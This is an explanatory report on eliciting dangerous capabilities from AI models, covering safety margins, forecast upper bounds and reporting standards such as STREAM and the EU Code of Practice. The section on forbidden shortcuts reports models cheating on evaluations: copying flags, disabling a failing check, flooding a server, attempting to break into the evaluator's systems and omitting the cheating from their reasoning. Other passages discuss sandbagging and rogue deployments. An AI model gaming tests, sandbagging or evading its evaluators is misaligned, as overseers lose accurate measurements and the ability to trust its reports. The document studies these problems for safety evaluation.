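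A test item usually stands for many similar problems whose solutions nobody has published, and remembering the answer to one does not help a model solve the others. Memorised knowledge can still be dangerous, since a model that has memorised an exploit for a widely used program can give it to an attacker. An evaluator could test for memorisation by changing details of the task, for example by moving the flaw to another part of the program, and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

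### Forbidden shortcuts

Agents with tools can also get credit without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search through CAISI's past test records for runs that exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how it was built. GPT-5 and o3 found published walkthroughs of Cybench challenges and copied the flags. When asked to fix a program that stopped at a failed internal check, o4-mini disabled the check. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding.

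Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. Models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws. The CVE-Bench loopholes were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models found them. Extra attempts would therefore push scores on those tasks towards 100% without measuring the models' skill at exploiting the known flaws.

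Attempts to cheat are much more common. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's automated monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. In one test that was misconfigured and impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

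Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI staff therefore read transcripts before publishing scores, and they know of no successful cheating in the published results.

The measured result can depend heavily on how evaluators count runs in which the model cheats. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same scaffold. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon (here the length of task the model completes half the time) of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but this removed all the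 data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

#### Does a shortcut count?

CAISI's *Background* treats a shortcut as a measurement problem whenever it defeats the evaluator's intention, even if the model broke no explicit rule. For a worst-case test, it also matters whether the shortcut would help an attacker outside the test.

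| Shortcut | What an attacker would gain from it |
|---|---|
| Copying the flag from a published walkthrough | Nothing against a new target, though attackers do look up published exploits for known flaws |
| Flooding a server instead of exploiting the named flaw | An outage, but no access to the server's data |
| Disabling the check that exposes a software bug | Nothing, because the bug remains |
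| Breaking into the evaluator's own systems | A different result from the one under test, and possibly a more serious one |

When a run shows the fourth kind of success, it makes sense to fail it on the original task, because a pass would credit the model with the wrong skill. It also makes sense to record the break-in separately, because it may be evidence of a dangerous ability.

Counting a cheating run as a failure can also understate a model's ability, since the model might have succeeded honestly if the loophole had been closed. When the result matters, the evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the task. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests removing files that leak the answer, adding hidden checks, and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. Blocking internet access stops models from looking up solutions, but it may also remove documentation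 that a real attacker would use. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install software and visit approved sites.

### Teaching a skill instead of revealing it

Fine-tuning can raise a score by unlocking an ability the model already had or by giving it a new one. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) describe this dilemma in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, where they consider how to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Heavy training on tasks like those in the test may give the model many new capabilities, so that the result is "overelicited", but with too little training the model might still be sandbagging.

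Training on tasks unlike the test doesn't resolve the dilemma, because it sometimes fails to reveal a hidden ability. Oak, the model that sandbagged only on capture-the-flag challenges, improved on them only after training on a capture-the-flag solution. But training this close to the test is also the most likely to teach a model an ability it didn't have.

The amount of training is some evidence of whether it taught the model something new or drew out what the model already knew. One worked solution, repeated many times, contains too little information to teach the answers to hundreds of unrelated science questions. If training on it raises the score on all of them, the model probably had most of that knowledge already. If the score climbs steadily over thousands of varied examples, the training more likely taught the model something new. The evaluator can also give the same training to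 a model that almost certainly lacks the skill. If the model under test rises from 20% to 60% and the comparison model from 20% to 50%, the training data could account for most of the gain. A small gain in the comparison model would be weaker evidence that the tested model already had the skill, because the comparison model may learn more slowly.

Whether training adds a skill or draws out one the model already has matters less if the threat actor could do the same training. For the well-resourced attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss test, a skill that takes a week of training to add is nearly as available as one the model already has. But if only the developer can train the model and outsiders can only send it prompts, they can't use a skill that the evaluator's fine-tuning added, and the score overstates what they could achieve. The evaluator may still need fine-tuning to rule out sandbagging,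 but should then keep it as light as possible and check how much skill it added.

### What an overestimate costs

A false alarm can delay the release of a useful model or put safeguards in the wrong place. If lucky guesses inflate a chemistry score, the developer may block legitimate questions from students while its security staff neglect a real problem in cybersecurity. If several alarms turn out to be scoring errors, decision-makers may not act on the next one. GPT-5.6 Sol could have caused a false alarm. One way of counting gave it a time horizon of more than 270 hours, but METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of existing models.

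An underestimate can be much worse, because a developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Suppose an unnecessary delay costs 1 unit and releasing a dangerous model costs 20. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, delay has the lower expected cost when

$$20p > 1-p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 5\%.$$

This argument supports acting on fairly weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't justify inflating the measurement, because the inflation can accumulate unnoticed. If a model's true score is 47%, choosing the luckiest configuration might add 8 points, counting fixable failures as successes another 8, and a safety margin 10 more. A decision-maker who sees only the total of 73% can't tell how much of it is caution. An unbiased score with a separate, explicit safety margin would be easier to check and change.

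### Two estimates for two kinds of use

Evaluators need separate scores for what ordinary users get from a model and what a determined attacker could get. AISI's *Incident Report* on a cyber test in July 2026 explains that AISI deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. These conditions are right for anticipating misuse, but they don't match what the public can use, so treating the result as the model's everyday behaviour would overstate it. Evaluators who test only the public product, however, could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

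An evaluator can avoid both errors by publishing two estimates. The ordinary-use estimate would come from single attempts by the released version, with its usual tools and with safeguards on. The maximum-effort estimate would allow the larger budget, repeated attempts, help and training available to a specified threat actor. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, so developers can already supply the two versions this comparison needs.

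The gap between the estimates also helps in choosing safeguards. Suppose a model scores 10% in ordinary use and 60% with maximum effort, and most of the difference comes from fine-tuning. Securing the weights would then protect against most of the danger. If the difference comes from a better prompt, securing the weights would do little, because anyone with an account could copy the prompt.

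## When does failing to find a capability suggest that it is absent?

A maximum-effort score is the best result that one group of evaluators achieved, and another group may do better. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no evaluation, however thorough, can set an upper bound on what a model can do. Their first premise is that there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out a model's best performance. Scores can plateau because the model has reached its limit or because the evaluators have run out of ideas.

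This premise is right, but a failed search is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an evaluator starts by thinking there is an even chance that a model can reach a dangerous level. If the search would find such an ability nine times in ten, then after a failure the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

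If the search would find the capability only three times in ten, the chance falls to 41%. Evaluators seldom know this detection rate, but known-answer checks give them a rough estimate.

Barnett and Thiergart's next premise is that methods improve after the test, so a model may later succeed where it failed before. They note that the same underlying model's scores often improve steadily and significantly, even on benchmarks without sudden jumps. An undated upper bound on a model's capability is therefore hard to defend.

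They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from what it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails every step of an attack may look safe, but it could learn what it lacks from the target's manuals and error messages. A long test also gives the model a chance to learn, so it reveals some of this ability, but it reveals less if a real attack would last longer or offer more to learn from.

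Together these premises rule out a proof that a model could never do something. A decision about releasing the model needs less than that. It needs a conditional bound, which states that no actor of a given kind, with given resources, is likely to do better before a given date. If $S_{a,r}(t)$ is the best score that actor $a$ could reach with resources $r$ by date $t$, and $\theta$ is the dangerous level, the claim is

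$$\Pr\big(S_{a,r}(t) \ge \theta\big) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of error that the decision-maker accepts.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that failing to find a capability can suggest it is absent when the concern is human misuse, since only abilities that people can bring out matter in that case. They don't think this reasoning works for a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found. Fine-tuning only partly solves this problem, because nobody can write training examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

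### Putting a test team in the attacker's place

One way to support a conditional bound is Redwood Research's argument that a strong enough test team can stand in for the attackers. When the argument compares 100 full-time contractors with lone-wolf terrorists, it relies on headcount and skill, both of which outsiders can judge much more easily than what a model might be capable of.

The argument is strongest for a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. It can also hold when some things do change. If someone publishes a better scaffold, for example, both the terrorists and the contractors can use it, so the contractors keep their lead. But their old score doesn't reflect the new scaffold, so they have to rerun the test with it.

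Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. Much of the difficulty is the community's size. Suppose one trick unlocks a dangerous ability, and people search for it independently. If each of 100 contractors has a 1% chance of finding it, the team has a 63% chance of success. If each of 100,000 hobbyists has only a 0.01% chance, ten of them will find it on average, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000. The team can therefore miss a trick that the hobbyists find, even though each contractor is 100 times as likely to find it as each hobbyist.

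Publishing a model's weights lets all of those people try, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A developer that still controls the weights can respond to a worrying retest result by restricting access, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, but after publishing them it can do little more than warn potential victims.

The size of the substitute team should match what the actor would spend on the model, which may be much less than the actor could spend. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a sophisticated attacker may prefer to work directly when a model isn't much better than people. They add that this changes if the model saves a lot of money or automates attacks on a new scale, even if it is less skilled than people.

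### Turning past gains into a safety margin

A safety margin is an allowance for capability that the test didn't reach or that later methods may unlock. In METR's 2024 example protocol, the evaluator measures the score, adjusts it by this margin to account for further elicitation or training, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold.

To get an idea of the right size, METR (2024) looked at how much post-training work had already improved GPT-4. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing servers, answering research questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had plateaued.

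| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as of June 2023, same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| Same model, with more tools and a second model choosing the best of eight possible actions at each step | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model already competently trained as an agent.

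The margin depends on the model and scaffold an evaluator tests. An evaluator who tests a raw model would have to allow for the whole rise from 5% to 38%. For a well-trained model in a simple scaffold, the margin would start from the 8-point gain, but that is a central estimate. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about zero to 16 points, so a cautious margin would be nearer 16.

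METR says its figures could be too high because it chose tasks on which current agents would score neither very high nor very low, which exaggerates the differences between them, and because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. They could also be too low, since METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's limited service, left out several obvious techniques, and didn't focus on dangerous tasks, where there may be more room for improvement. Two popular open-source agents also did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator who uses a poor scaffold needs a bigger margin.

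The same margin in percentage points represents different amounts of improvement at different scores. Going from 30% to 38% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4. The same multiple would raise a score of 5% to only 7%, and a model at 95% cannot gain 8 points. An alternative is to state the margin as an equivalent increase in training compute, as AISI did when it quoted gains of five- to twentyfold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some enhancements achieve gains in that range at less than 1% of the cost of the extra training. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a particular test, a five- to twentyfold gain is equivalent to a margin of 7 to 13 points. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to predict future gains in the same unit, but they warn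 that their work contains a lot of guesswork.

An evaluator can also be cautious by setting a low threshold. METR's 2024 protocol set its threshold deliberately low, suggesting that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Frontier models have long since passed that threshold.

### An example with a retest date

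A hypothetical company hosts a model on its own servers and worries about a criminal group with five members and $50,000. The company decides that the model would be dangerous if the group could get it to complete 60% of a set of intrusion tasks. A test team stronger than the group works on the model for three months and gets it to complete 38% of 200 fresh tasks.

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
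| Measured score | 38% |
| One-sided 95% upper limit, allowing for sampling error | 44% |
| After adding 8 points for elicitation the team missed | 52% |
| After adding 2 points a month for better public methods, at three months | 58% |
| Threshold | 60% |

The 8 points come from the largest gain that second teams achieved on the company's earlier models. The 2 points a month come from rerunning an old, unchanged model with each new public scaffold. On these figures the adjusted score reaches the threshold after

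$$\frac{60-52}{2} = 4 \text{ months}.$$

The company therefore schedules a retest after three months, which leaves a month to run it and to install safeguards if necessary. That is little time, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one to two weeks as the minimum for one of its evaluations. Adding the allowances together is cautious, because it assumes both that the sample was unlucky and that the elicitation was poor.

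The same figures would be a reason not to publish the model's weights, because the adjusted score would cross the threshold in the fourth month and the model would still be in circulation years later. The company would also have to account for everyone who might download the model, instead of only the five criminals.

### Acting on the upper limit of a forecast

The example follows a general rule, which is to forecast a range for what the actor could achieve and to act when the range's 95% upper limit crosses the threshold, even if the central forecast is still well below it. The rule relies on a probability rather than a guarantee, and people can later check that probability against events.

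METR's protocol applied a version of it to the measured score. If the 95% interval still includes the threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks, with a statistical correction for analyzing the data more than once, or treats the model as having crossed the threshold. Extra runs reduce only the sampling error. In the invented example, testing a million tasks would remove the 6 points for sampling error but leave the other allowances unchanged.

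In November 2025, METR made a dated forecast of this kind while assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It was concerned about AI systems that could speed up AI research tenfold or survive independently of people. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It repeatedly resampled its past data to generate many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate, extended each one forward, and took the 97.5th percentile. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release.

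The result was an upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most other ways of extrapolating to stay below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too little for either danger, partly because agents tend to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. The forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which METR did not verify, that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically.

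A percentile covers only the uncertainty that the forecaster included. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks puts Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. A forecast that extended that trend by six months would have been out of date as soon as the model appeared. Upper limits need extra room for jumps like this, and the trend itself can't show how much.

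METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

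For that report, METR had access to the companies' best internal models, their unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used them. *Progress Report March* (METR, 2026) credits this access with letting METR state a bound without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Evidence from use is especially valuable for supporting a claim that a capability is absent. Engineers who rely on agents every day have a strong interest in getting the most out of them, so their failures to get agents to do something reflect a much larger search than any test team could run. This evidence helps less with abilities that the engineers have no reason to use, such as hiding from an investigation.

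### When tests can only miss

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when tests give only lower bounds. In their model, danger lies on a single scale, and an AI system's true level is $y_t$. The estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. If $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$, the probability that the estimate is no higher than $y$ is

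$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the sensitivity $k$ is constant, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than $m$ is $e^{-km}$, and the average shortfall settles at about $1/k$.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per level, there is just under a 10% chance of never noticing that AI systems have crossed the threshold, even when they reach level 10. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built hard enough tests, that chance rises to 40%. Quadrupling the sensitivity below level 6 lowers the chance to about 10% again. But if the threshold lies in this poorly tested range, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%.

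The same formula gives a safety margin. Setting $e^{-km}$ to 5% yields

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k},$$

so $\hat{y} + 3/k$ is a 95% upper limit on the true level. With a sensitivity of 2 per level, the margin is 1.5 levels. With a sensitivity of 0.5 it is 6 levels, more than half of the scale, and the upper limit says almost nothing. Tests that produce only lower bounds can therefore support an upper limit, provided the evaluator knows how often they miss. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually hard to establish.

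### Trying to beat the score

The most direct way to check a claimed bound is to have a second team try to exceed it. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe an earlier project in which they and two colleagues attempted InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges. The best published result with GPT-4o was 40%, and they reached 92% after five weeks of work.

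They then opened the search to outsiders. In March 2025 they ran a hacking contest with 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. They had aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half, but four of the seven AI entries solved 19. Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing, but their own results suggest that part of the surprise came from newer off-the-shelf agents and easier challenges. One of those four entries was theirs, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of challenge. The older agent on which they had based their forecast solved 14, so the challenges were easier than they had intended.

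A larger contest later that month is better evidence that inviting outsiders helps. The best outside agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while the best of Petrov and Volkov's own agents solved 5. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, which Petrov and Volkov's software wasn't designed to do. A second team can immediately expose a limitation like this, which the first team might mistake for a limit of the model.

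Some of the largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an AI model has to work out for itself. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an unverified result with the company's agent framework. Bigio and Sanders's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes rerunning an OpenAI model after finding that the standard test software discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the resulting score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a result with open-source agent software.

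| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 36.08% | Symbolica's agent framework |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About a third of the later score | 38.3% | Keeping earlier reasoning and summarising old context |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | Strands Agents' software |

The official scores are designed to measure only what the language model does without such software, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* explains, so they were never meant as upper bounds. Still, anyone who had read the 30.2% as a limit on Opus 5 would have been wrong by up to 70 points, and ordinary programmers could have made the changes. Symbolica and Strands Agents were promoting their own software, and their comparisons are fair only if the earlier scores come from equally hard games.

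A case from August 2025 is closer to a dangerous capability. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5's cybersecurity skills were comparable to those of its predecessors. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, agree that this was true of the model by itself, but report that switching to GPT-5 doubled the performance of the automated hacking agent sold by their company, XBOW. XBOW didn't rerun OpenAI's tests, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's scores were wrong. It suggests that a new model can perform only slightly better than its predecessors in one scaffold and much better in another.

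We can't use these cases to estimate how often official estimates are too low, because teams usually have no reason to publish a second attempt unless it beats the official score. METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which found no significant difference, is one of the few published attempts that found no improvement. To measure the rate fairly, evaluators would have to commission second attempts in advance and publish all the results.

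Petrov and Volkov propose paying bounties to outsiders for this. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues against doing such work publicly, because poor elicitation creates false confidence and good elicitation helps to amplify the models. For dangerous skills, a private second team avoids most of that amplification, but fewer people take part. Reviewers can also check the developer's argument without attempting the tasks, as METR (2026) did for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

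### Comparing the forecast with what happened

An upper limit forecast for a specific date can be checked against later estimates. METR's 2025 forecast put OpenAI's upper limit at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, is below that limit. But the interval around that estimate extended far above the limit, and the estimates that treated cheating differently were also far above it. The June estimate is therefore consistent with the forecast limit but can't confirm it.

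The tasks were part of the problem. When METR made the forecast, it estimated the longest horizon its task suite could measure by combining the best agent's result on each task, which gave about 10 hours. The suite could therefore barely register a breach of the 13-hour limit. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is far less certain than the lower end. A safety argument needs the upper end, but a model that solves nearly every task leaves few failures from which to judge its limit.

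Evaluators also have to calculate the forecast and the outcome in the same way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring a 14-hour result, which exceeds the 2025 limit, down to 11.2 hours, within the limit.

One comparison is little evidence of a forecaster's reliability. If the stated confidence is 95%, about one bound in twenty should fail. By the same calculation as for zero successes, a forecaster whose first 20 bounds all hold could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%. Putting the rate below 5% would take 59 bounds in a row that hold. Since each bound lasts six months, that record would build slowly unless many evaluators pooled theirs.

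## What would an evaluator have to report?

People can check a forecast against later results only if the original report explains how the evaluator reached it. The report also has a more immediate use. A developer deciding on a release, or a regulator reviewing that decision, has to judge how far the worst case may lie above the measured score. For that, they need to know:

- The assumed threat actor's skills, money, time and access to the model. A score that covers a lone hobbyist is a poor guide to a well-funded gang.
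- The exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect refusals.
- The score at several token budgets, with the slope at the cap. Readers can then see whether the model was still improving when the evaluator stopped it.
- The number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them. "Solved in ten attempts" could mean that any attempt succeeded, that most did, or that the model picked the right answer from ten.
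- The help the model received, including documents, hints and feedback on its answers.
- The effort spent on the search, in staff hours and computing costs, and the methods that failed. If the list contains only prompts, nobody tried a better scaffold.
- The results of known-answer checks on models with hidden abilities.
- The number of runs the evaluator repaired, reran or excluded, and how it counted cheating. The rule for cheating alone can change the result drastically, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.
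- The safety margin, the reasons for its size, and the date when the conclusion expires.

These items all concern how the evaluator ran the test. A report also has to describe the choice of benchmark, which NIST's draft guidance covers separately.

### What STREAM requires

Developers usually publish their test results in a model report, or system card, released with a new model. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for these reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting a stricter version. Three criteria concern elicitation and three concern performance.

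| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluator tested, whether any matches the released one, and whether they had full or reduced safeguards | If the evaluator didn't test the released version, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the evaluator tried to get past them | How rigorous those attempts were, or why there were none |
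| Elicitation methods | Prompts, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning, in brief | The same in detail, with the fine-tuning data, the way the team designed its prompts, and time or token limits |
| Scores | Suitable summary figures, such as the mean or maximum | The reason for choosing those figures |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results with, for example, different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there were none | Summary figures for each condition, or the reason there were none |

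STREAM also requires evaluators to state which scores would count as evidence that a dangerous ability is absent. In an invented example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. The developer reasons that the test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails it couldn't do the work. This reasoning accounts for how hard the questions are, but a low score rules out the ability only if the evaluator also elicited the model well.

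The standard grades the reporting, not the test, so a clear account of a poor test can earn full marks. This is deliberate, because outsiders can then see that the test was poor. But some poor tests would still be hard to spot. For example, an evaluator can get full credit for reporting a single token limit without showing whether the score was still rising at that limit. No criterion specifically covers known-answer checks, failed methods or the safety margin.

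One of the standard's sample tables shows why the details matter. A fictional model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with a better scaffold. Adding a larger budget and taking the best of five answers raises the score to 63.7%. Because that last step changes two things at once, a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the budget. In the standard's sample description of elicitation, "best" means the highest-scoring answer, which an attacker without an answer key couldn't reliably pick out.

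### Three model reports from 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had co-written STREAM, used it to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Two graders assessed most of the tests independently, then settled disagreements with the third. The companies' safety teams could object before the grades became final.

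Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. Individual reports did much worse, even on their best-documented tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, even in part. These include the criteria on elicitation methods and on what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a different approach would have raised the scores.

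Missing details can hide a real improvement. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct option. The test's designers later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct option, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, although that version also used slightly different questions.

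The sample is small, and all three reports came out before STREAM. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

### Keeping estimates, ranges and forecasts apart

STREAM requires the number of runs but has no special rule for claims about attempts that nobody made. Singh and Singh propose one for pass@k. If the evaluator made at least $k$ attempts at each task, it can report a direct estimate, along with the prompt, token limit and scorer. For a larger $k$, they would have the evaluator report three things:

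1. the exact quantity it wants to know and how it sampled the attempts
2. the range of values compatible with the data, or a confidence interval
3. any forecast from a fitted curve, labelled as dependent on its assumptions, with evidence of how well it predicted results left out of the fit.

The evaluator also has to disclose whether it gave the model extra attempts at the hardest tasks. This can be a sensible use of money, but the usual calculation of the range assumes the same number of attempts at every task.

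An evaluator would also have to report how they treated tasks with no successes. Singh and Singh give a 71.3% failure rate after 1,000 attempts for programming contests. This rate depends on the assumption that the model has no chance of solving the 87 of 140 problems that it failed in all 10,000 attempts. With a standard adjustment that allows for a tiny chance of success, the same data give 67.8%.

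### The European Union's rules

Elicitation has become partly a legal matter in the European Union. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to address risks of large-scale harm, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them one way to show that they comply.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to use elicitation that is "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Examples include adjusting the computing budget, scaffold and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At the very least, signatories have to match two things:

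- the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario
- the tools and scaffolds that the model is likely to have in real use.

The first of these amounts to testing for a specified threat actor, but the appendix doesn't describe the actors. The Code is more concrete about people who might break into the company to steal the model, describing a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A provider could describe its misuse actors in similar detail.

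Before releasing a model, signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, they explain how they elicited the model's capabilities, what safety margin they used and what could invalidate their conclusion. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. Signatories must update the report if, for example, the model gets new tools or more computing power per task, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models.

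The Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If 10% of the runs failed because of a software fault, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one failed run.

#### Legal status in late 2026

Appendix 3.2 is part of the Code, which providers sign voluntarily, and they can demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act itself is legally binding, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

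According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

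### Gaps in both standards

Neither STREAM nor the Code covers everything a reader needs to judge the worst case.

| What the reader needs | STREAM | EU Code's Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Type of actor | Results of risk modelling; elicitation has to match the relevant actors |
| Version and safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Budget curve and slope | Limit only | Only a general account of elicitation |
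| Attempts and combining rule | Sampling method and number of runs | Only a general account of testing and scoring |
| Help | Tools | Only a general account of testing |
| Search effort and failed methods | Effort spent on getting past safeguards, but not failed methods | Resources given to the test teams, but not failed methods |
| Known-answer checks | No | No, though elicitation has to minimise the risk of sandbagging |
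| Repaired and excluded runs | No | No, though random samples may reveal faults |
| Safety margin | No | Yes |
| Expiry | Predictions of near-term performance | Conditions that would undermine the conclusion, and regular updates |

STREAM is more specific than the Code about how evaluators ran the test, but less specific about how long the conclusion holds. Both leave out discarded settings, which the International Network's rule requires evaluators to record. Known-answer checks are probably the most serious omission, because no other item on the list directly shows whether the elicitation procedure can uncover an ability the model is known to have.

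### What companies promise and disclose

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the published safety policies of twelve companies. For their commitments on elicitation, OpenAI scored 90%, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Scores were lower on the questions that matter for a safety margin. Seven companies scored 10% or less on accounting for improvements such as new scaffolds and fine-tuning, and ten scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes, such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of elicitation.

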